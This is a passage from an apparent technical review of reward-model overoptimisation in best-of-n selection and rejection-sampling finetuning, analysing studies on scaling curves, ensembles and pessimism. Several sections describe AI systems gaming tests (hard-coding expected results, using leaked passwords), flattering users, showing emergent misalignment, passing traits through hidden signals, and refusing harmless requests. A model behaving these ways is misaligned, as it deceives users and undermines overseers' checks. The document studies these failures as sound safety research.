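where the KL divergence comes from the usual best-of-n formula. The researchers chose this curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, where its predictions held.

The number $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how soon the errors catch up. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.35$, it gives:

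| $n$ | KL divergence in nats | $d$ | Gain $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.43 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.67 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.36 |

The curve is flat near its peak. Eight samples give about the same gain as 64, so a developer who is unsure where the peak lies loses little by staying below it. The gain disappears at about $n = 9{,}500$.

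Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Independent noise makes quality rise more slowly than the score, which lowers $\alpha$. They think the eventual decline, and so $\beta$, comes mostly from completions unlike those in the proxy's training data, where features such as length no longer correlate with quality. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy was hardly better than chance, whatever its size. Two policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one had less to gain.

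The gold model is only a reward model. If it shares a bias with the proxies, such as one toward long answers, the experiment counts that bias as quality. The gold labels were also perfectly consistent, unlike human labels.

### What later experiments changed

Other researchers have reproduced the rise and fall with different models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used open models and flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the curve Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, also fits DPO and similar methods.

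Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 completions per prompt. The best gain that any $n$ could achieve rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

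Their theory treats the quality of completions as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $p$ is the share of all possible completions that are relevant to a given prompt, no method of using the comparisons can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Beyond a certain KL divergence, the preference data contains no more information to guide selection. Since the divergence grows roughly as $\log n$, the sensible number of samples $n$ grows approximately in proportion to the number of comparisons $M$.

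The rise and fall is also less universal than the early results suggested. Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics collections and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both question and answer, the accuracy of the chosen answers showed no statistically clear decline by $n = 256$ for any reward model on either collection. But when the researchers hid the questions, one reward model's choices on the harder collection were most accurate at $n = 4$ and had lost six percentage points by $n = 256$.

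In tests of 65 combinations of task and reward model on public data, with 32 answers per prompt, failures were rare and all involved writing code. Developers who draw 10 to 30 completions per prompt for finetuning stay below that number, so a single round is probably safe from overoptimisation on many tasks with checkable answers. The tests provide little evidence about advice, style or other requests whose answers a program can't check.

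#### Can quality turn more than once?

Khalaf and colleagues prove a theorem under which, as they state it, the true quality of best-of-n changes direction at most once as $n$ grows. If so, a developer could raise $n$ until quality stopped improving and be sure they had found the peak.

The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose answers scoring below the 50th percentile are wrong, those between the 50th and 99th are right, those between the 99th and 99.99th are wrong, and those above the 99.99th are right. Best-of-10 then returns a right answer about 90% of the time, best-of-1,000 about 10% of the time, and best-of-100,000 nearly always.

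Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version. Let $Q(u)$ be the average quality of completions at percentile $u$ of the scores, with $u$ running from 0 to 1. The average quality of the winner is

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du,$$

and $V$ can have no more turning points than $Q$. Stopping at the first decline is therefore safe if quality rises and falls only once along the ranking.

The formula also shows why small tests can miss a problem. If the scorer goes wrong only in the top 0.1% of completions, best-of-16 picks one of these 1.6% of the time, while best-of-1,000 picks one 63% of the time. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the outcome depends more on a scorer's accuracy among the best answers than on its average accuracy.

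### Using fewer samples

The easiest remedy is a smaller $n$. Gui and colleagues set a cap on $n$ using completions whose correctness they knew. They split each task's data in two and used one half to check whether the top four of 32 ranked completions were correct less often than average. If so, they chose a cap using that half and measured its effect on the other half. The check reliably predicted where a cap would help, about as well as the scorer's ordinary ranking accuracy did, and the cap was competitive with soft selection.

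Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, similarly uses known outcomes to tune $n$. They also propose drawing a random number of samples, equal to one plus a Poisson-distributed number. A developer can then adjust the strength of selection smoothly by changing the Poisson distribution's average. If scores are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, the resulting policy is almost identical to the ideal KL-regularised policy, with a KL divergence of at most 0.007 nats.

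Capping $n$ can't fix a flawed scorer, and it loses any gains from a larger $n$ on prompts where the scorer is reliable. It also requires true labels for at least a sample of completions.

### Soft selection

Soft selection can pick a lower-scoring answer when the top answer's lead may be noise. Aminian and colleagues found that it helps most when the reward model is poor, so it suits scorers with many moderate errors.

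Soft selection does little against a single huge scoring error. Suppose three completions score 10, 2 and 1.9, and the 10 is a mistake. At a selection temperature of 1, soft selection keeps the first completion 99.9% of the time. A higher temperature would protect against this error but would bring selection closer to a random draw for every other prompt.

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) therefore adapts the selection rule to the distribution of scores. Its analysis favours soft selection when very high scores are rare and a more pessimistic rule when the scores have a long upper tail. Gui and colleagues note that the method needs no labelled outcomes because it uses only the scores. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a tail of overrated answers from a tail of excellent ones.

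### Ensembles

A developer can train several reward models and combine their scores, hoping the models make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
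|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Overrated by one model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 9 | 3.4 | 2 | −0.5 |

The mean picks the overrated answer, while the other two rules pick the sound one. In the experiment, with 44-million-parameter proxies and a quarter of the labels wrong, selecting by the mean led to overoptimisation. The minimum and the penalised mean showed none up to $n = 12{,}500$. At that point, the ensembles' gold scores were about 75% better than the average for a single reward model. With clean labels, they were about 30% better.

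If all five models overrate the same answer, every way of combining them selects it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because their members shared similar patterns of error. Models that were pretrained separately made better ensembles than models that differed only in finetuning, but even the separately pretrained models shared errors. The models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles differed only in finetuning, so their clean result may be partly due to the gold model, which would not penalise a bias it shared with the proxies.

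These results are from 2023, with reward models that are small by current standards. Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share one network except for the final layers, ensembles that train a small set of added parameters for each member, and methods that average the members' parameters into one model. Members that share more are more likely to make the same mistakes, so these versions may provide less protection than ensembles of separate models.

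### Pessimistic reward models

Instead of combining scorers, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, retrain one to distrust its own favourites. Their method starts from an ordinary reward model. At each step, best-of-n picks the completions this model likes most, and training lowers their scores relative to those of a reference policy, usually one that imitates the dataset. A second term keeps the reward model consistent with the human preferences:

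$$\min_r\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{reference}}[r]}_{\text{lead of its favourites}} \;+\; \beta\,\underbrace{\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(r)}_{\text{error on human preferences}}.$$

A completion keeps a high score only if the preference data supports it. In summarising Reddit posts, the selected summaries beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% with the ordinary reward model.

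The theoretical guarantee applies only to policies whose completions resemble those in the preference data. If $\beta$ were too small, the reward model would also lower the scores of good answers just because they are unusual.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism at selection time and leaves the reward model unchanged. It adapts curiosity-driven exploration, which rewards a learning system for seeking out the unfamiliar, to penalise unfamiliar answers instead. This is easier to add to an existing system, but it would probably miss a bias towards long, conventional answers, because such answers look familiar.

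### Selection rules with guarantees

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) asks how badly best-of-n can fail for a given accuracy of the scorer. If $\varepsilon$ is the scorer's root-mean-square error, the paper constructs a case in which best-of-n falls short of the best policy by at least

$$(1 - e^{-3})\sqrt{\frac{n\,\varepsilon^2}{32}} \approx 0.17\,\varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

With an error of 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.03 at $n = 4$ and 0.27 at $n = 256$. This is a worst case, designed so that the error is large on a few completions but small on average.

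The paper's alternative, called inference-time pessimism, has a guarantee that doesn't deteriorate as $n$ grows. Aminian and colleagues explain that it replaces the KL penalty with one based on the $\chi^2$ divergence, which averages the square of the weights that selection puts on completions. Large weights then become expensive quickly. With a suitably scaled penalty of strength $\beta$, the best weight for a completion is

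$$w(y) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{r(y) - c}{\beta}\right),$$

where the cutoff $c$ makes the weights average 1. The weight rises in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially. A completion scored 10 above the cutoff gets five times the weight of one scored 2 above it, whereas exponential weighting at a temperature of 1 would give it about 3,000 times the weight. A huge error still wins too often, but it no longer decides everything.

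Guarantees for pessimistic selection limit the damage from a given scoring error but don't reduce the error itself. If a reward model systematically gives long answers higher scores, a pessimistic rule will still favor them, only less strongly. The rule can also be too cautious when the scorer is accurate, so *Best-of-Tails* switches between optimistic and pessimistic selection.

### Collecting labels where the scorer will fail

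Another approach is to correct the scorer before using it, by asking experts to label some completions. If these are sampled from the model's ordinary outputs, they will rarely include the ones that the scorer overrates and that training will later make common.

In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) study which completions to label when a cheap judge stands in for an expert. They use a method called envelope sampling to look for completions that could become common after training on some reward close to the current judge's. In practice, they train a model on the current judge's reward, then sample from it with extra weight on its less likely outputs.

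They work out the savings for a simple model with one good output and $K$ rare bad ones, all of which the judge overrates. Suppose $K = 100$ and the original model produces the bad outputs with a combined probability of 1%. Their bounds imply, with 95% confidence, that after about 7,000 labels on ordinary samples, enough errors remain uncorrected for hard optimisation to concentrate on them. With envelope sampling, about 1,500 labels are enough to find and correct all 100.

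Correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking in experiments on writing clinical notes and on a controlled test of sycophancy, but correcting it with ordinary samples did not. The method assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the expert, which a developer usually can't check. The theory also assumes KL-regularised training. For best-of-n, a simple equivalent would be to label the top-scoring completions from a pool much larger than the one used for training.

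### Does this carry over to finetuning?

Most of this evidence, including the best-of-n curves from Gao et al., Coste et al., Aouad et al., Khalaf et al. and Gui et al., comes from selecting among completions when the model answers. When any of these teams, or those of Eisenstein and Xu, also trained a policy, they used reinforcement learning. Aouad et al. list policy training as something still to be tested. A direct test would be to finetune models on the best of 4, 16, 64 and 256 completions and have people judge the results.

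If the finetuned model imitated the selected answers perfectly, the curves would carry over exactly. Real finetuning captures only part of the selection, which should delay both the gains and the decline.

Finetuning may pass on a scorer's biases more faithfully than its good judgements. Random scoring errors largely cancel during training because they push the model in different directions on different prompts, whereas a systematic bias pushes it the same way every time. Length and formatting also carry over to new prompts more easily than facts do. This prediction is based on how the training works and still needs to be tested experimentally.

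Repeated rounds make overoptimisation more likely because, in the ideal case, $t$ rounds of best-of-$n$ are equivalent to one round of best-of-$n^t$. In the length example, three rounds of best-of-4 would take the average answer from 300 words to 403, then 477, then 534. For the scorer that fails only in the top 0.1% of completions, one round of best-of-16 would raise the share of flawed completions in the model's output to 1.6%, and three rounds, equivalent to best-of-4,096, would raise it to 98%. Capping $n$ in each round therefore offers little protection unless the developer also limits the number of rounds or updates the scorer between them.

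Gao and colleagues estimate how much retraining the reward model helps reinforcement learning. Their curve predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$ if a developer splits training into $k$ equal stages and retrains the reward model before each one. Retraining reduces the errors that appear as the model moves away from the reward model's training data, but not the ordinary noise that lowers $\alpha$. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant across stages.

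The remedies may also work less well in training than in selection. Coste and colleagues found that taking the minimum of five reward models prevented overoptimisation with best-of-n. With PPO, it only reduced the problem, and they also needed a small KL penalty. Without an ensemble, PPO needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably. However, when Xu and colleagues used pessimistic reward models, a policy trained with PPO and no KL penalty performed well even though it had moved far from the original data.

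## Which behaviours does selection change that nobody scored?

A reward model trained to recognise helpful answers may also rank flattering answers above blunt ones, so selecting with it could make the finetuned model more flattering, although nobody asked for flattery. To measure such side effects, Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, gave models one of four known faults, including sycophancy, finetuned them on their own completions, and checked whether the fault had become more or less common. When a reward model chose the completions, sycophancy fell in only two of 20 runs. The other three faults changed about as much without selection as with it.

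### Four planted faults

In each run, the researchers first trained a model on a small dataset that taught it one fault. They then had the faulty model answer a set of new prompts (500 in their example) and finetuned it on those answers. They measured the fault before and after this second round of training.

- For sycophancy, the model saw about 20 problems about greatest common divisors in which the user proposed a correct answer and the assistant confirmed it. The test used incorrect answers and counted how often the model agreed.
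- For reward hacking, it saw about 1,000 examples of gaming simple tasks. The test had 24 tasks, with openings such as a leaked password, a choice of lenient grader, or code tests that the model could pass by hard-coding the expected results.
- For emergent misalignment, in which harmful behaviour spreads from a narrow topic to unrelated ones, it saw 3,000 examples of risky financial advice. GPT-4o then graded its answers to open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.
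- For a spurious correlation, it saw restaurant reviews in which a mention of "ambiance" always went with a positive rating. In the test reviews this link was reversed.

Reward hacking here refers to the model's behaviour in its answers to the test tasks, not to exploiting the reward model that selects its training data.

The full study covers seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The two largest were trained with one seed each and the others with five. Results varied so much between runs that the standard deviation often exceeded the average change, so Africa and Mani mainly report the share of runs in which the fault became rarer. A share of one half means the fault didn't change in a consistent direction. This measure ignores the size of the change, so a fall of half a point counts as much as a fall of 40 points.

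### Reward-model selection against no selection

In the runs closest to ordinary rejection-sampling finetuning, the faulty model wrote several completions per prompt (the paper does not give the number), and an independent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, picked the best. The comparison runs used a single greedy completion per prompt, with no scoring. Both versions used four models with seven to nine billion parameters and five seeds, making 20 runs per fault.

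| Fault | Reward model: runs in which it fell | Reward model: average change, points | Greedy: runs in which it fell | Greedy: average change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 13 of 20 | −6.2 | 14 of 20 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 15 of 20 | −0.5 | 16 of 20 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 8 of 20 | +1.7 | 8 of 20 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 2 of 20 | +1.5 | 6 of 20 | −0.7 |

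Reward hacking fell by about the same amount in both versions, so training on the model's own text was enough to reduce it, and the reward model probably contributed little.

Sycophancy is the only fault whose average moved in opposite directions. If rises and falls were equally likely, the probability that at least 18 of 20 runs would move in the same direction is 0.0004. But that calculation treats the runs as independent, and they come from only four models, with five seeds each. If a model's seeds tend to move together, the evidence is closer to four observations, and four models would all move the same way by chance one time in eight.

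An even split is also the wrong comparison, because sycophancy fell in fewer than half of the greedy runs too. The greedy average is negative only because a few larger falls outweighed the other runs. Even if all the runs were independent, a gap as large as two falls against six would arise by chance about 24% of the time. Africa and Mani tested several other methods directly against the greedy runs, but not reward-model selection. They also count the 18 runs without a fall as increases, which is correct only if sycophancy changed in all of them.

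Greedy decoding also complicates the comparison, because the two versions differ in how they generate text as well as in whether they score it, as Africa and Mani acknowledge. Drawing at random from the completions that the reward model scored would have removed the difference in generation.

Their other methods give some support to the idea that selection raises sycophancy, but they also show that something else can raise it too. One method draws three completions and keeps the one to which the model itself gives the highest average log-probability per token. It raised sycophancy by 4.2 points on average. Sycophancy also rose by 7.8 points when the model rewrote its own draft and by 6.0 when it attached a score to its single answer, though neither of those methods chooses among completions.

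The starting model mattered more than any of these differences. Across five methods that did not use the outside reward model, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 0.2 in the version Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Developers often apply rejection sampling to models that already follow instructions, so the side effect may be small in those cases.

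### More candidates did not mean a larger effect

If choosing better completions caused the drop in reward hacking, choosing from more completions should cause a larger drop. Africa and Mani tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with three scoring methods: the model's confidence in its answer, a separate ranking model applied to completions from different decoding methods, and the model's own grades. The table shows the reported change in reward hacking, in per cent.

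| Scoring method | 1 candidate | 2 candidates | 4 candidates | 8 candidates | 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | −17.1 | −12.2 | −19.5 | −17.0 | −9.8 |
| Ranking model | −14.6 | +9.8 | +4.9 | −7.3 | −9.8 |
| Own grades | −22.0 | −11.9 | −7.3 | 0.0 | −7.3 |

A single candidate, which leaves nothing to select, gave the largest reduction for two of the methods and nearly the largest for the third.

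The units of the reported changes are uncertain. The paper gives a reward-hacking rate of 22.78% before this training, although the average elsewhere in the study is about 76%. A companion test with the same stated starting rate reports a fall of 39.0, which is impossible in percentage points. The figures may be relative changes, or the starting rate may be wrong. Either way, the results do not improve steadily with more candidates.

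#### Nearly flat curves

The score-behaviour curves support the same conclusion, because most are too flat for selection to matter much. In most of the combinations Africa and Mani plotted, the rate of the fault varied by less than ten percentage points between the lowest- and highest-scoring tenths. For reward hacking in the 70-billion-parameter instruction-following model, it ranged from 47% to 56%.

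Even if the curve climbed steadily across that range, selection would have little effect. The best of three completions is, on average, at the 75th percentile, compared with the 50th for a random one, so selection would raise the rate by a quarter of nine points, or about 2.3. That is far too little to explain a change such as the 27.7-point average fall in reward hacking that the ranking model produced in the main experiment. Africa and Mani attribute the larger effects to a mismatch between the training text and the model's usual output.

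However, a shift of 2.3 points is larger than the 1.5-point rise in sycophancy under the outside reward model, so selection could have caused that rise even if the curve is nearly flat. The published curves don't settle whether it did, because they describe the study's other scorers.

Reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed a clearer trend with score, with the highest-scoring completions cheating less often than the lowest-scoring ones. Africa and Mani call this consistent with selection making reward hacking more common, but under their own proposition selection should make it less common. Reward hacking did fall in this model, by 14.9 points on average.

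#### The reversal in larger models

Reward hacking rose in all ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, by an average of 23.0 points, but fell in 58% of runs with smaller models. Emergent misalignment fell in all of its ten runs at 70 billion parameters, by an average of 22.2 points.

Africa and Mani suggest that a larger model carries out a cheating strategy more coherently, so its completions agree and training reinforces them. As evidence that coherence matters, they report that sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while reward hacks took many forms. But the ten runs cover only two models and five methods, with one seed and no greedy comparison. The large models were also trained at a lower learning rate and for more passes over the data. The reversal could come from the model's size, the training settings, or training on the model's own text, regardless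 of how that text was scored. A developer who tests a scoring rule on a small model should repeat the test at the size intended for release.

#### What the planted faults can't settle

A fault deliberately introduced with a few dozen or a few thousand examples may be easier to remove than one that arose during ordinary training. Language models also did some of the grading, so grading errors add to the uncertainty about changes of only a point or two.

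The paper contradicts itself about what its scores mean on StrongREJECT, a test that uses forbidden requests. The average score rose from 0.003 before training on the model's own answers to 0.113 afterwards, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs. The main text says that higher scores mean more harmful compliance, but an appendix treats higher scores as safer and describes the same rise as a recovery. Most of the paper follows the first reading, under which nearly every run made the model more willing to help with forbidden requests. Until Africa and Mani correct the discrepancy, the scores are weak evidence that training made the model either more or less safe.

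### Do reward models prefer sycophantic answers?

A reward model can score agreement highly because the people who labelled its training data preferred it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

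The researchers next used best-of-n sampling, drawing up to 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and selecting the best with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. As the number of candidates grew, two kinds of sycophancy became rarer: changing an answer to fit the user's stated belief, and repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

Sharma and colleagues built a second scorer from the same reward model by starting each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The answers this version selected were consistently less sycophantic than those the original selected. A developer who compared the original's selections only with unselected answers would have seen an improvement and missed the remaining bias.

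The same reward model gave a different result in reinforcement learning. As Anthropic trained Claude 2, the poem mistakes became more common, and so did feedback that changed with the user's opinion of a text. The starting model and prompts differed from those in the best-of-n test, so the algorithm may not be the cause. But a best-of-n test doesn't reliably predict what training will do.

#### Convincing falsehoods

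In a harder test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write persuasive, sycophantic answers that agreed with them. The Claude 2 reward model scored these above a bare correction 95% of the time. This overstates its bias towards agreement, because only the sycophantic answers included an explanation. When the corrections explained the user's mistake, the reward model usually scored them higher, but for the most difficult misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

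The researchers then told a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers for each misconception, and used the reward model to choose the best one. For the most difficult misconceptions, the chosen answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect scorer, which always chose a truthful answer if there was one, reduced this to about 25%. In those remaining cases, presumably none of the 4,096 answers corrected the user, so no scoring rule could have selected a truthful one. In about half of all the difficult cases, a truthful answer was available but the reward model chose a sycophantic one.

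All these models are now several years old. More recently, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared preferred and rejected answers in three datasets. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This is a weaker and more varied bias than a simple preference for flattery. A reward model trained on such data may still learn to agree with users who are right and then do the same with users who are wrong.

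#### Why the average score can mislead

One way to check a reward model is to ask whether sycophantic answers score higher on average. For best-of-n that is not enough. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that the result depends on how often the behaviour appears near the top of the ranking. In the notation used earlier, where $F(y)$ is the share of samples that score lower than $y$, selection multiplies the rate of a behaviour $B$ by

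$$n\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(y)^{n-1} \mid B\big].$$

With two candidates, this exceeds 1 exactly when the average percentile of completions with the behaviour is above the 50th. With more candidates, the power $n-1$ puts most of the weight on the highest percentiles.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are sycophantic. Half of these are clumsy flattery and rank in the bottom 5% of all answers, while the other half are subtle flattery and rank in the top 5%. Sycophantic and honest answers then have the same average percentile, 50, so best-of-2 leaves the sycophancy rate at 10%. But best-of-4 raises it to 18.5% and best-of-16 to 56%. The check therefore has to look at the highest-scoring answers, selected from as many candidates as the developer plans to use.

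### Variety

Selection can narrow a model's range without making any single answer worse. Suppose a model writes stories in ten styles, each 10% of the time, and the scorer always ranks the styles in the same order. Random selection preserves the mixture. With best-of-4, 34% of the selected stories are in the top-ranked style and less than 1% are in the bottom three combined. The chance that two stories share a style rises from 10% to 23%. With best-of-16, the top-ranked style makes up 81% of the stories, and the chance that two share a style is 69%.

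If a scorer's ratings don't depend on style, selection leaves the mix of styles unchanged, but the KL divergence is usually the same as with a scorer that favours some styles. Loss of variety therefore has to be measured separately.

Measuring variety takes several answers per prompt. One method is to count the distinct answers or approaches among, say, eight samples. Another, for problems with a checkable answer, is to measure how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. If a best-of-n run solved 45% of problems at the first attempt and 62% within eight, while a random run solved 40% and 70%, selection would have improved single answers but reduced the range of alternatives. Comparing the best-of-n run only with the original model would not isolate the effect of selection, because the sampling temperature also affects variety, as Dong and colleagues found.

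Sharma and colleagues, citing a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues, note that the method used to optimise a reward model also affects how diverse the resulting policy is. Measurements from reinforcement learning therefore don't transfer directly to rejection-sampling finetuning.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A cautious model may refuse to answer "How do I kill a Python process?", a harmless question about computers. Whether selection makes such refusals more common depends on where the scorer ranks them. A reward model for helpfulness will probably rank them near the bottom, so selection almost eliminates them. A scorer that measures only possible harm may rank them near the top, making them more common, like the type C answers in the earlier example.

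Selection on some prompts may also change how the model answers others. A developer who selects refusals only for dangerous requests, where they are appropriate, might still end up with a model that refuses harmless requests more often, because the same parameters produce both kinds of answer. A test for this has to include harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

Safety tests can hide the problem by counting every refusal as a success. Africa and Mani's test for emergent misalignment did this, although most of its questions were harmless, such as a request for three philosophical thoughts about humans and AI. Refusals made up only about 1.2% of the responses in a set of 95 evaluations, but emergent misalignment fell by an average of only half a point under the outside reward model, so a slight change in refusals could produce a fall of that size. Reporting refusals separately would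 show whether it did.

### Traits that survive filtering

Removing every completion that shows an unwanted behaviour can fail to prevent side effects, even if the filter makes no mistakes.

The sycophancy experiments already contain an example. In Africa and Mani's training data the user was always right, so every confirmation was correct, yet models trained on it later agreed with users who were wrong. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result for a two-billion-parameter Gemma model trained to praise users and confirm their correct solutions. A filter for false agreement would have passed every training response. Neither dataset included a user who made a mistake, so the models had no examples from which to learn when to disagree.

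#### Honest code, suspicious reasoning

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test case. A model could pass that test only by writing special code for it, which they counted as a hack. When told to pass the tests even if this meant writing such code, the model hacked 28% of the time. The researchers then sampled ten completions per problem, selected for honest solutions, and removed any remaining hacks, which left 146 examples.

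Before finetuning, the researchers removed the instruction that had encouraged hacking. The finetuned model hacked more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When they left the instruction in place during training, hacking fell, as one would expect from training on honest solutions.

The reasoning before the code may explain this. Half of the training examples mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. When the prompt contains the instruction, this reasoning is a response to it. Training without the instruction teaches the model to reason about passing the tests unprompted, and on some new problems it acts on that reasoning.

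One reader of the post suspected that the dataset still contained hacks. The researchers replied that they had read many of the examples and removed two or three hacks that the automatic judge had missed, and that they had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Another reader thought the filter might favour problems that were hard to hack, so that the model learned to talk about hacking where hacking was of no use. Drawing ten completions per problem reduces this bias, because at least one is usually honest even for tempting problems, but it may not eliminate it. Several readers asked for a run trained on the code alone, without the reasoning, to test the proposed explanation directly. The researchers agreed but had not done this run.

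The effect also depends on the starting model. After training on the same 146 examples, GPT-4o hacked more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. One reader suggested that such models already think about hacking, so the honest endings have the stronger influence. For every model, however, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it.

Sampling with one prompt and training with another is a common way to teach a model to behave as if it had received a helpful instruction, but it can also teach the model the side effects of a harmful one. Developers can avoid this risk by using the same prompt for both stages.

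Wichers and colleagues use this mechanism to reduce unwanted behaviour. They add a request for the behaviour to the training prompts and leave it out afterwards. Because the prompt asks for the behaviour, the model learns less of it as a general habit. Telling the Gemma model during training that the user's solution was correct reduced its later agreement with wrong answers in most cases. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". The experiments used fixed datasets, so it remains unclear how well the method offsets a bias in a reward model's choices.

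#### Traits with no visible trace

In the coding experiment, a careful reader could at least find the suspicious reasoning. *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper by Cloud and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that one model can pass a trait to another through hidden signals in its text. If so, a filter that reads the completions would not detect those signals.

Africa and Mani tried to include this effect in their study but dropped it because fewer than 20% of 25 runs produced a measurable preference. Their training examples paired number sequences with a question about the model's favourite animal and always gave the answer "owl", so the trait was stated openly. The failure shows that their set-up was unreliable, but it is weak evidence about hidden transmission.

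The coding researchers expected that a purely hidden signal would not carry over to a different base model. Because their data affected every model they tried, they concluded that the visible reasoning caused at least part of the effect. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the data, so a hidden signal may also have contributed there.

If hidden signals do pass most easily between related models, rejection-sampling finetuning favours them, because the model that writes the samples and the model that learns from them are usually versions of the same one. This matters most when a developer discards the current model and trains a clean checkpoint on its selected answers, as Meta did in each round of *Llama 2*, because those answers could pass some of the old model's faults to the new one.

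## How can helpfulness and safety be scored together?

Selecting only for helpfulness can favour unsafe answers, while selecting only for safety can favour refusals. A developer can score every sample for both, but best-of-n needs a single ranking, so the developer must decide how to combine the two scores. That decision determines how much risk a useful answer can carry before it is excluded from the training data.

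Consider the question "How do thieves break into locked cars?", which could come from a worried owner or from a thief. A model might write five answers:

- A gives detailed instructions.
- B gives a broad overview of well-known methods and explains how to guard against them.
- C is a bare refusal.
- D is a muddled answer with a few usable details.
- E lists tips for protecting a car without explaining how thieves work.

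### The combining rules

Write $h$ for an answer's helpfulness score and $s$ for its safety score, both between 0 and 1. The developer can combine them in several ways:

- a weighted sum, $w h + (1-w)s$, where $w$ is the weight on helpfulness;
- a product, $h \times s$;
- the minimum, $\min(h, s)$, which judges an answer by its weaker side;
- thresholds, which admit an answer only if $h > \tau_h$ and $s > \tau_s$;
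- a switching rule, which ranks by $s$ in some cases and by $h$ in the rest.

The table applies the first three to the five answers, with made-up scores.

| Answer | $h$ | $s$ | Sum, $w = 0.5$ | Sum, $w = 0.8$ | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.53 | **0.78** | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.85 | **0.78** | 0.73 | **0.60** | **0.70** |
| C | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
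| D | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Scoring on helpfulness alone selects A, the detailed instructions, and scoring on safety alone selects C, the refusal. An equally weighted sum, the product and the minimum of the two scores all select B. A weighted sum with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness selects A.

A weighted sum trades helpfulness against safety at a fixed rate. At $w = 0.8$, one point of helpfulness counts as much as four points of safety, so A's lead of 0.25 over B in helpfulness outweighs its deficit of 0.75 in safety. B wins for any weight between 0.25 and 0.75, E wins between about 0.14 and 0.25, and the refusal wins below that. D never wins, because B scores higher on both measures.

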